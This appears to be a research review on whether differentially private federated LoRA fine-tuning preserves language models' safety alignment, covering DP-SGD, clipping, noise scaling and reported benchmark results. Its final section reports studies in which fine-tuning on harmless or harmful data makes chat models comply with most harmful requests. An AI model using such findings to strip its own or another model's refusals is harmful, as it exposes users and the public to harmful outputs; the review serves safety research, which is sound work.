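# Does Differentially Private Federated Fine-Tuning Preserve the Safety Alignment of Language and Vision-Language Models?

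## What are private federated fine-tuning and safety alignment?

Federated fine-tuning lets several organisations adapt one language model together without pooling their data. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. Differential privacy (DP) sets a mathematical limit on how much the finished model can reveal about any one record or participant. To meet that limit, training caps the size of each contribution and adds random noise. Safety alignment is earlier training, usually done by the model's developer, that makes a chat model refuse harmful requests and avoid toxic or biased output.

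Hospitals are the usual example. They have plenty of text to train on, and the single hospital in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model* had 14,479 of its own physician letters to train on. But a model trained at one hospital often does badly at another, and privacy rules make it hard for hospitals to pool their notes. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used federated fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. With two sets of clinical notes representing two sites, the model's strict F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for finding medical terms in intensive-care notes rose from 0.345 to 0.850. Pooling the data would have given 0.856. In one variant, the sites also add Gaussian noise to what they send.

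Those scores measure information extraction. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also trained to refuse harmful requests, and a hospital that deployed the adapted model as a chatbot would presumably want it to keep refusing them. The question is whether an aligned model still refuses as often, and stays as free of toxicity and bias, after several parties fine-tune it with clipping and noise on harmless data. The same question arises for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Researchers have mostly studied ordinary fine-tuning, private training on one machine, and attacks on federated systems separately, so much of the answer has to be inferred from those settings.

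### One round of federated training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging. The participants are "clients", which may be phones or hospitals. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each chosen client runs ordinary gradient descent on its own data, in small batches, for one or more passes.
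3. Each client sends back its new weights or, equivalently, the difference from the weights it received. That difference is its update.
4. The server averages what it gets, weighting each client by its number of training examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

A hospital with 9,000 notes therefore counts three times as much as one with 3,000. Whether averaging works can depend on where the models start. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, the resulting network performed badly. When the two networks had the same starting point, the averaged network performed better than either of them on the full training set. Every federated round also begins from a shared model.

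The raw data stay with each client, but the updates that clients share can still reveal them. In a simple model with one input per word, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Larger models are harder to attack, but the review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* cites work that recovered large parts of the training data from shared gradients. The finished model can also reveal training data. *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, which studies radiology reports, warns that a model fine-tuned on clinical text may reproduce identifiable content from it.

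### Why clients send adapters

An eight-billion-parameter model means eight billion numbers per client per round. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoids most of that. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and computes with

W₀ + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries; with r = 8 the two small matrices have 65,536 between them, or 0.4%. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that each new task needs from 350 GB to 35 MB. In the hospital system, sending only these adapters reduced communication by 98.5%.

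B starts at zero, so BA is zero and fine-tuning starts from exactly the model the developer aligned. Any later loss of refusals must come from BA.

*FedMentor* (Sarwar and Dipta, 2025), a federated system for mental-health text, averages the A matrices and the B matrices of the clients' adapters separately. The product of these two averages is generally different from the average of the clients' products. For example, suppose each matrix is a single number, and one client sends B = 1, A = 1 while another sends B = −1, A = −1. Each client's product is a change of +1, but the averaged adapter makes no change. In practice, clients start each round from the same A and B, so their matrices shouldn't drift that far apart, but the server's model still only approximates the average of their changes.

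### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the following definition. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one unit of data, and for any set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here, an outcome is a trained model, and ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose an outcome has a 1% chance when your record is absent. With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4, so including your record can raise that chance to at most 7.4%, plus δ. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and doesn't limit this outcome's probability. δ allows a small probability that the pure ε bound fails, and Abadi and colleagues prefer it to be less than one divided by the number of records.

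They meet the definition with DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and takes a step. DP-SGD first shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a clipping norm C, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.

Take two examples, C = 1 and σ = 1:

- The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so DP-SGD divides it by 5 and gets (0.6, 0.8).
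- The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, below the limit, and stays as it is.
- The sum is (0.9, 1.2).
- Say the random draw is (−0.5, 0.7). The noisy sum is (0.4, 1.9).
- Dividing by two gives (0.2, 0.95), and the weights move a small step against that vector.

Without clipping and noise, the average gradient would have been (1.65, 2.2). Clipping reduced the first example's gradient from ten times the size of the second's to twice its size. Because both gradients pointed the same way, clipping did not change the direction of their sum, but the noise did. With two examples, the noise is about as large as the signal. Real runs average over far more examples, which makes the noise in the average smaller.

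Clipping limits the length of the gradient that any one example can contribute. Without a limit, no fixed amount of noise could hide that contribution, so adding Gaussian noise is not enough on its own to make training differentially private. Sarwar and Dipta state an (ε, δ) guarantee for each client, but their printed algorithm adds noise without a clipping step. Under the definition above, that noise doesn't establish the guarantee unless something else bounds the updates (this is an inference, and they don't discuss it in those terms).

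Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget, and the total depends heavily on the "accountant", the method used to add it up. For a run of 10,000 steps that each sample 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues report that an older theorem gives ε ≈ 9.34, while their own method gives ε ≈ 1.26. The reported ε is therefore an upper bound on leakage, and values from two papers are comparable only if they were computed with comparable accounting methods.

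Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, tested how much leakage DP prevents in practice. They planted repeated copies of a sentence containing a secret code in the training text of GPT-2 models, making up 0.25% of the samples. After full fine-tuning without DP, the model could reproduce the whole sentence. DP, even with fairly loose privacy budgets, substantially reduced both the risk of extraction and the success of membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given text was in the training set. The models were small and old, and were trained on one machine without federation.

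Adapters also reduce the total noise that DP adds. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022) point out in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* that this noise grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters. Training the rank-8 adapter instead of the full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix above shrinks that square root from 4,096 to 256. When the team used DP-SGD on pooled data to train only small added modules, a RoBERTa-Large classifier scored 87.8% on a sentence-inference test at ε = 6.7, compared with 90.2% without privacy.

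### Whose data, and hidden from whom

The definition does not specify what counts as one unit of data. The unit is a single training record under example-level DP and everything one client contributes under client-level DP. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, argued for the client-level version on phones, since one user may supply thousands of examples and type the same sensitive phrase in many of them. Their algorithm, DP-FedAvg, samples clients at random, clips each client's whole update to length C and adds noise to the average. At ε = 4.6 on data from 763,430 users, it matched the accuracy of non-private training, but it needed about 5,000 users per round instead of 100 and roughly 60 times the computation.

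Having many clients makes that possible. In *DP-LAC*, Mehmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned TinyLlama-1B with LoRA across 1,000 simulated clients under client-level DP. On a two-way sentiment test, the standard method with a fixed clipping threshold C scored 84.6% at ε = 8 but only 55.8% at ε = 2, barely better than guessing. Adjusting C during training raised the ε = 2 score to 70.5%.

Neither client-level nor example-level DP suits hospitals well. Client-level DP would hide whether a given hospital took part, which is often public anyway, and in a federation of five, one hospital's contribution is hard to hide. Example-level DP, which each hospital can get by running DP-SGD on its own machines, protects a single note, so a patient with forty notes gets a much weaker guarantee than the stated ε suggests. The natural unit would be the patient. A claim of "DP" in a hospital paper is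 hard to interpret without knowing which unit it refers to.

The other choice is who adds the noise. Xu, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *DP-DyLoRA*, lay out the options for client-level DP. If the server adds noise once to the sum, it protects clients from anyone who later sees the model, but the clients have to trust the server with their exact updates. If every client adds the full amount before sending, nobody needs to trust the server, and the noise piles up to the point where, in their judgement, nothing can be learned. The way out is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum. Each client then adds a small share of the noise. For n clients with equal weight:

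| Who adds the noise | Who sees a client's exact update | Noise per coordinate in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The server | None |
| The server, once | The server | σC/n |
| Each client, in full | Only that client | σC/√n |
| Each client, a share, under secure aggregation | Only that client | σC/n |

With 1,000 clients and the same σ, full noise at every client leaves the average about 32 times noisier than noise added once.

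### How developers train and measure safety alignment

Alignment usually begins with supervised examples. People (or another model) write good answers to many prompts, including polite refusals of harmful requests, and training raises the model's probability of producing those answers word by word.

Preference training follows. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the classic recipe, a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

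Pr(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Scores of 2 and 0.5, for instance, correspond to an 82% chance that the annotator picks the first answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation trains on the pairs without a reward model, raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Both methods change the same weights that a later fine-tuning run modifies, so there is no separate refusal component to protect unless an operator adds an outside filter.

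Refusal rate is the share of test prompts that the model declines. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. In work on backdoors, where an attacker plants a hidden trigger, ASR is instead the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. It can be hard to decide which answers count as refusals or as harmful. A keyword test looks for phrases like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts every answer without them as a successful attack. A judge model, usually another language model with a scoring rubric, classifies answers by whether their content is harmful.

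A keyword test and a competent judge can give very different attack success rates (ASRs) for a model that noise has damaged. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 200 harmful prompts after private training, refuses 150, answers 20 harmfully and produces gibberish for 30. The ASR is 25% under a keyword test that counts the gibberish as successful attacks, but 10% under a judge that counts only the harmful answers. The refusal rate is 75% in both cases. A paper that reports only one of these numbers could make the model look fragile or fairly robust, depending on which one it reports.

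Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model refuses harmless requests. Tests for it tend to use prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "how do I kill a Python process?" Without these tests, a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe.

Toxicity tests run a classifier over the model's output. Sarwar and Dipta report the mean toxicity score and a "safe rate", the share of outputs that count as safe. The classifier detects hostile or obscene language, so a politely worded recipe for poison may well get a good score, and a toxicity test therefore can't replace a refusal test. Bias tests compare how the model treats different groups. For example, they swap the group named in an otherwise identical prompt, or ask a question with too little information to answer and check whether the model answers with a stereotype.

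### What the privacy guarantee leaves open

None of these measures appears in the definition of differential privacy. A training procedure that ignores its data is perfectly private, with ε = 0, whether it always returns the original aligned model or always returns a model that answers every harmful request.

The inequality shows the same thing for more realistic procedures. Let S be the set of all models that have lost their refusals. DP limits how much adding or removing one unit of data can change the probability of landing in S, but it doesn't limit the probability itself. If fine-tuning on ordinary hospital notes ended in S 90% of the time with a particular hospital and 88% of the time without it, the difference would be well within the limit for ε = 2. This is a short inference from the definition of DP.

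Client-level DP limits how far a single hostile client can shift that probability, but the bound loosens quickly as more clients act together. When honest clients' data all pull the model in the same direction, a hospital can't tell from ε whether the refusals will survive, because that depends on how the clipped and noisy updates change the weights.

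## What do clipping and noise do to the update that an aligned model receives?

Each step of private training moves an aligned model's weights by the average of clipped gradients plus a random vector. The random vector is often longer than the average, even with LoRA and a large batch.

### How long the noise is

Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer (2023), in *DP-AdamBC*, give the variance of DP-SGD's noise in each coordinate, after division by the batch size b, as (σC/b)². With d trained parameters, the squared length of the noise is the sum of d such terms, so the length is about

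σC√d / b.

The clipped average gradient can't be longer than C, because it is an average of vectors no longer than C.

In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrices, putting a rank-8 adapter on two of those matrices in each layer gives 64 adapters of 65,536 parameters each, so d = 4,194,304 and √d = 2,048. With σ = C = 1 and b = 1,024, the noise has length 2 and the gradient has length at most 1. In practice the gradient is much shorter, because the gradients from different examples point in different directions and partly cancel. Training all seven billion weights with the same settings would give noise of length 82.

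Private training still works because the noise spreads evenly over about 4.2 million perpendicular directions. The noise along any one direction fixed in advance has a standard deviation of σC/b, or about 0.001, and a gradient of length 0.1 is a hundred times larger.

The two parts also add up differently over many steps. Random steps partly cancel, so after T steps their sum has length about 2√T, while a gradient that keeps pointing the same way grows in proportion to T. Leaving out the learning rate, which multiplies everything equally:

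| Steps | Consistent gradient of 0.1 per step | Total length of the noise | Noise along the gradient's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 40 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.1 |

This is a simplification, because in a real run later gradients correct noise that raises the training loss. Noise in directions where the training loss is flat gets no such correction and stays in the weights, which matters for refusals if they depend on those directions.

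The table also holds σ fixed, so its longer runs have a weaker privacy guarantee. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound in which, apart from logarithmic factors, ε grows with √T and shrinks with σ. Keeping ε fixed therefore requires σ to grow with √T. Total noise scales as σ√T, so it then grows in proportion to T, as fast as the total gradient. Batch size also cancels out, because a larger batch samples each record more often and so needs a larger σ. The noise-to-gradient ratio is therefore proportional to √d/(Nε), where N is the number of training records. For a given task and clipping norm, a cleaner update then requires fewer trained parameters, more data or weaker privacy, though this is an inference from the scaling and not a result the paper states.

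If five hospitals each run DP-SGD with the settings above, their independent noises partly cancel when averaged, leaving noise of length 2/√5, or about 0.9, for each local step. Client-level DP adds much more noise in small federations because the number of clients in the round replaces the batch size in the formula. With ten hospitals and σ = C = 1, the noise would have length 205 on an update of length at most 1.

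### What Adam changes

Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's running average gradient by the square root of its running average squared gradient. Without privacy noise, a parameter with a small but steady gradient moves about as far per step as one with a large steady gradient.

Adam divides each coordinate's update by the square root of its average squared gradient. DP noise adds its variance, (σC/b)², to that average and dominates it under typical settings. Adam then divides every coordinate by nearly the same constant, so it behaves like DP-SGD with momentum at a different learning rate. A coordinate whose steady gradient is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation moves about a tenth as far as it would without noise. When Tang and colleagues trained a text classifier on pooled data with both methods, the training-loss curves almost coincided.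 Their correction subtracts the known noise variance from the average squared gradient, and it improved accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points over the uncorrected method.

The formula has a further consequence for an aligned model, which Tang and colleagues don't state. With plain gradient descent, doubling σ doubles the random part of each step. With Adam, once noise dominates, doubling σ also doubles the denominator, so the random part of the step stays the same size and the learned part halves. Two Adam runs with the same learning rate, one at ε = 1 and one at ε = 8, might therefore move the weights about equally far in random directions and differ mainly in how much they learn. Noise does dominate in the 7-billion-parameter example, where its variance in an average coordinate is at least four times the squared gradient.

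### What clipping removes

Noise partly averages out over many steps, but the error from clipping doesn't, because it points in the same direction at every step. Suppose nine routine clinical notes each have the gradient (1, 0) and one unusual note has (0, 10). The plain average is (0.9, 1.0), and more than half of that comes from the unusual note. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, DP-SGD shortens that note's gradient to (0, 1), and the average becomes (0.9, 0.1). Clipping has turned the update by about 42 degrees, and a larger batch with the same mix of notes wouldn't reduce that angle.

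Clipping bias reduces the influence of examples with large gradients the most. These tend to be examples that the model predicts badly, such as a rare diagnosis, an odd writing style or a mislabelled record. Under client-level DP, the clients with the largest updates lose the most influence. An example that would strongly weaken a model's refusals may also have a large gradient, which is one reason to think that clipping could protect those refusals.

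Lowering the clipping threshold C reduces noise but generally increases bias. If every gradient is shorter than C, lowering C to the length of the longest gradient reduces the noise without adding bias. Once C is below nearly every gradient's length, halving it halves both the gradient and the noise, so their ratio doesn't improve. The best value of C also falls during training, since gradients usually shrink as the model fits the data while the noise stays at σC.

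DP-LAC, the adaptive method from Mehmood and colleagues, lowers C as training goes on:

1. In the first round, each client computes its update and tries several clipping thresholds on it with simulated noise. It picks the threshold whose result has a loss closest to that of the untouched update.
2. The client sends only a vote for the nearest value on a public list running from 0.1 to 80. The server adds noise to the vote counts and starts with the most popular value.
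3. After each later round, the server measures the loss on public validation data. If the loss fell from 0.60 to 0.54, it multiplies C by 0.54/0.60 = 0.9, which also cuts the noise by 10%. If the loss rose, C stays where it is.

Step 3 uses no privacy budget, because it relies only on the already private model and no other client data. Tuning C by trial and error does use privacy budget. Mehmood and colleagues cite a theorem under which a procedure that tunes its own settings may guarantee only 3ε when each run guarantees ε, so they gave every competing method that was tuned a third of the budget. With this adjustment, DP-LAC scored 67.7% on the two-way sentiment test at ε = 2, and the best competing method scored 57.9%. At ε = 8, on a test of whether a sentence answers a question, a competing method scored 68.3% and DP-LAC scored 67.9%.

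The gain at ε = 2 seems to depend on the public validation data. A variant without such data, which uses a third of its budget to estimate the clients' losses, scored 55.0%, lower than a tuned fixed threshold. A group of hospitals may not have public notes that resemble their private ones.

### Noise in a product of two matrices

So far the calculation has treated the trained numbers as if the model used them directly, but LoRA multiplies them together. If ξ_B and ξ_A are the noise in the two adapter matrices, the model receives

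(B + ξ_B)(A + ξ_A) = BA + ξ_B A + Bξ_A + ξ_B ξ_A.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, rank r and noise of standard deviation s in each adapter entry, the three noise terms have these sizes:

| Term | Expected squared length | At the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| ξ_B A | 4,096 · s² · (sum of A's squared entries) | Present |
| Bξ_A | 4,096 · s² · (sum of B's squared entries) | Zero, since B is zero |
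| ξ_B ξ_A | 4,096² · r · s⁴ | Present |

*Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (Wen, Xu et al., 2025) gives a similar formula with an extra factor r in the first two terms, which a direct calculation doesn't give. The two formulas agree on the s⁴ term. Doubling the noise in the adapters doubles the length of ξ_B A but quadruples the length of the product term, ξ_B ξ_A. At the start of training, the product term is longer than ξ_B A when s exceeds the typical size of A's entries. If those entries are around 0.01, the product term is negligible at s = 0.0001 and dominant at s = 0.1.

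Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, identified this amplification and proposed it as a reason why LoRA does poorly under DP. For a run with batch size 200 at ε = 6, which needs σ = 0.99, they estimate that LoRA produces about three times as much noise as full fine-tuning. That looks too high for a single step, because it equals √8 × 0.99, the ratio when s is set to σ without dividing by the batch size or multiplying by the learning rate. If both are included, with a learning rate of 0.1 and C = 2, the product term in one step would be about 0.3% of the noise in full fine-tuning.

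Noise that accumulates over thousands of steps is a more plausible source of trouble. *DEeR* (2024) reports that the noise terms ξ_B A and Bξ_A both grew round after round when 12 federated clients fine-tuned BiomedCLIP, a biomedical image-and-text model, on endoscopy images. Both terms grew faster at smaller ε.

### Does freezing A help?

Sun and colleagues' remedy, FFA-LoRA, keeps A at its random starting values and trains only B. This removes two of the three noise terms, leaving only ξ_B A. Averaging also becomes exact, because every client has the same A. However, the update can only use the r input directions set by A's starting values.

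The FFA-LoRA experiments used RoBERTa-Large, a language model used here for classification, with three clients that each held mostly one kind of label. Each client added its own noise under example-level DP. On MNLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary LoRA's accuracy fell from 82.0% without privacy to 39.5% at ε = 6 and 33.8% at ε = 1, about what random guessing would score. FFA-LoRA's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 78.8% and 75.1% at the same two ε values. But on the sentiment test, the two methods were within half a point of each other at every ε.

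Later comparisons have not reproduced a gap as large as the one on MNLI:

- Liu and colleagues, using a smaller RoBERTa and 20 clients with less skewed labels, got 81.0% for ordinary LoRA and 81.7% for FFA-LoRA on MNLI at ε = 3.
- Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on maths problems. At ε = 1, ordinary LoRA with federated averaging solved 15.5% of the GSM8K test of school-level word problems, and FFA-LoRA solved 14.2%.
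- Kuo, Raje and colleagues (2024), in *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication*, added noise once at the server under client-level DP, and found that FFA-LoRA failed to improve on LoRA with or without privacy.

The algebra of the product is right, but how much it matters in practice depends on the setting. The collapse on MNLI probably came from combining noise with very different clients. The MNLI results had a standard deviation of 14 points over 20 runs at ε = 6, which suggests that some runs learned the task and others made no progress.

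The number of trained parameters matters more reliably. Kuo and colleagues tried ranks from 1 to 256 on Reddit comments and found that large ranks did better without privacy, while small ranks did better with it. This is consistent with the noise length growing as √d, where d is the number of trained parameters, since going from rank 8 to rank 128 multiplies the length of the noise in the adapter by four.

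### Training both matrices

LA-LoRA, the method in *Rethinking LoRA*, updates B on odd local steps and A on even ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this removes the product ξ_B ξ_A, since each step adds noise to only one matrix. The product is absent within a single step, but after one odd and one even step the weights contain (B + ξ_B)(A + ξ_A), which includes it again (this is an inference from their update rule). If alternation helps, the more likely reason is their other argument, that each matrix's gradient depends on the current value of the other, so updating both at once adjusts each to an outdated value of the other.

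LA-LoRA also smooths the noisy gradients by replacing each entry with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours on each side in the same row or column, with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 divided by 16. If the noise is independent across entries, this cuts its standard deviation roughly in half. Smoothing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because it uses only the already private gradients and never goes back to the private data (the post-processing property). It's less clear why smoothing should preserve the useful part of the gradient better than the noise, since neighbouring entries in these matrices have no obvious relation.

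The results are strong on images. With Swin-B, an image classifier, on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet set at ε = 3, Liu and colleagues measured:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA with DP | 30.6% |
| With smoothing only | 49.9% |
| With alternation only | 53.1% |
| With both (LA-LoRA) | 62.0% |

On language tests, LA-LoRA's gains were between one and five points. Privacy noise may not be the main problem that LA-LoRA fixes. Tightening ε from 3 to 1 lowered accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet only from 30.6% to 30.2% with ordinary LoRA, and from 62.0% to 60.7% with LA-LoRA. I would expect larger drops if noise were the main problem.

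They also measured how sharply the loss curves around the final weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, the largest curvature rose from 45 without privacy to 115 at ε = 1 for ordinary LoRA, and from 33 to 70 for LA-LoRA. In that setting, a small further change to the weights could raise the loss faster after private training. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) criticises both freezing and fixed alternation for ignoring the different roles of A and B. Its method instead chooses which matrix to update in each layer as training proceeds.

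FedASK, from Wen and colleagues, keeps the noise out of A but still lets A change. During a private round, each client trains only B. It then compresses its product BA with a shared random matrix and sends the result to the server. A second exchange lets the server reconstruct the average product almost exactly. The server factors that average into a new B and a new A using a singular value decomposition, so the new A incorporates what the clients learned.

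On Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on general instructions at ε = 1, FedASK scored 45.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and ordinary federated averaging scored 42.1%. On Llama-2-13B, FedASK was the best method in the comparison but still lost more than half of its maths score, solving 50.0% of GSM8K problems without privacy and 22.7% at ε = 1. Federated averaging fell from 48.5% to 15.5%.

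Wen and colleagues also observed that noise sometimes improved results, and they suggest that it acts as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting the training data too closely. The evidence for this is weak. FedASK's MMLU score rose from 46.15 without privacy to 46.25 at ε = 3, and its score on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, rose from 15.24 to 15.85 at ε = 6, which is one more problem solved. Federated averaging solved two more problems at ε = 1 than without privacy, and two fewer at ε = 3. These differences are too small to need an explanation, and on GSM8K noise lowered every method's score at every ε.

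### DP-FedLoRA at ε = 25

In *DP-FedLoRA*, Xu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) add noise at a different point, after each client has trained its adapter normally. The client clips the finished matrices A and B to a norm of 0.1 each, then adds Gaussian noise before sending them. They fine-tuned a compressed Llama-2-7B on instruction data over 200 rounds, with two of the 20 clients taking part in each round. After trying several settings, they chose ε = 25 because it gave the lowest and steadiest training loss.

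They report scores for seven federated algorithms on MMLU, on BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and on CRASS (questions about what would have happened if something had been different). Four of the seven:

| Algorithm | MMLU, no DP → DP | BBH, no DP → DP | CRASS, no DP → DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (federated averaging) | 44.64 → 42.45 | 38.96 → 38.52 | 38.09 → 22.73 |
| FedProx | 44.70 → 41.92 | 38.79 → 37.33 | 40.90 → 25.00 |
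| SCAFFOLD | 43.68 → 41.92 | 39.88 → 37.70 | 29.54 → 25.00 |
| FedAvgM | 42.07 → 42.57 | 38.29 → 37.48 | 38.64 → 20.45 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that counterfactual reasoning is especially vulnerable to the noise. They may be right, but the CRASS test probably had only about 44 questions, since most of the scores are multiples of 1/44. FedAvg's score would then have fallen by about seven questions. Scores fell for all seven algorithms, but they were all tested on the same questions, so the seven results are not independent.

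The steady MMLU scores also need careful interpretation, because a private run in which the model learned nothing and was only mildly disturbed could produce them. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 had already learned most of what MMLU tests, and neither Xu and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues include the model before fine-tuning in their score tables. GSM8K is a better gauge of learning in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because the fine-tuning data consisted of maths problems, and the GSM8K scores dropped steeply.

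None of the main experiments on DP-LAC, FFA-LoRA, LA-LoRA, FedASK, DP-FedLoRA or sparse communication measured refusals, toxicity or bias. Several used models such as RoBERTa and Swin, which output labels and so cannot refuse requests.

### When ε is too large to mean much

One way to read ε is through an attacker who starts with even odds that your record was in the training data and then studies the model. Ignoring δ, the attacker's confidence can rise to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε):

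| ε | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 6 | 99.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% |
| 25 | Certainty, to within one part in 72 billion |

Once ε reaches about 6, the privacy guarantee alone allows an attacker to be nearly certain. Real attacks usually succeed much less than the bound permits, and Du and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments showed that even loose privacy budgets can reduce extraction. But with budgets this loose, the evidence for protection comes mostly from tests against known attacks rather than from the theorem.

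The stated ε also may not cover every observer. Liu and colleagues' ε applies only to outsiders who see just the finished model. Under their theorem, the ε against the server is √(N/q) times as large, where N is here the number of clients and q is the share that takes part in each round. With 20 clients and q = 0.2, the multiplier is 10, so their language results at ε = 3 correspond to ε = 30 against the server.

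For DP-FedLoRA, ε = 25 appears to cover one matrix in one round. Xu and colleagues don't describe adding up the privacy loss over their 200 rounds. Their measured noise variance at rank 32, 151.47, also matches what their formula gives if each matrix gets the full ε = 25 in a single round (assuming δ = 0.00001 and two clients per round). The simplest rule for a whole run, stated in *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026), is to sum the ε and δ of all rounds. Each client takes part in about 20 rounds and sends two matrices each time, so by this rule the total ε for just one adapted weight matrix would be around 1,000. Tighter accounting would give a lower total, but still far above 25. The noise formula has also been proven only for ε below 1.

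A weak guarantee can still come with a large perturbation. By the same arithmetic, each entry of a DP-FedLoRA matrix gets noise of about 0.019. A 4,096 × 32 matrix has 131,072 entries, so the noise has a norm of about 7, while clipping limits the norm of the matrix itself to 0.1. The update that the model receives is therefore nearly all noise. The guarantee is weak despite this because an attacker checking whether one particular record changed the matrix needs to look along only one direction, where the noise is 0.019 and the signal can be five times larger. A hospital therefore can't judge from ε alone how far private training has moved an aligned model's weights.

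## How much safety does fine-tuning lose without any privacy noise?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even with no clipping or noise, so privacy isn't necessarily the reason a model refuses less after private training. Published increases in attack success rate (ASR) range from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points. They depend on the data, on whether training changes all the weights or only an adapter, and on settings such as the learning rate. Nearly all the measurements come from ordinary training on one machine.

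### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models for one pass over Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of everyday instructions with answers. Before and after, they gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5:

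| Model | Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Openly harmful data did much more damage. After five passes over 100 harmful examples, the rate was 80.0% for Llama-2 and 91.8% for GPT-3.5.

The Llama-2 runs on harmless data followed the official recipe, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00002. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.00005 and cut the batch size to between 16 and 64, the harmfulness rate generally went up. More passes over the data didn't reliably raise it, perhaps because an overtrained model gets worse at answering anything, including harmful requests. The fine-tuned models consistently complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning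 more often than with other harmful requests, so a hospital that looks only at the average could miss a large loss of safety in one category.

### Collapse after 100 examples

Newer models can lose far more. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Li and colleagues adapted to clinical notes. They also made versions of each with extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Each version then got five passes over 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. The test was HEx-PHI, the benchmark that Qi and colleagues built, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives the ASR:

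| Starting model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 256 refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 256 refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
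| Qwen2.5, 10,000 refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The extra safety training in the table used supervised examples. To check that this wasn't the cause of the safety loss, Guo and colleagues also aligned a Llama 3.1 model with direct preference optimisation. Its ASR rose from 0% to 66.96% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and to 67.88% after 5,000. The difference between 100 and 5,000 examples is about three harmful answers on 330 prompts.

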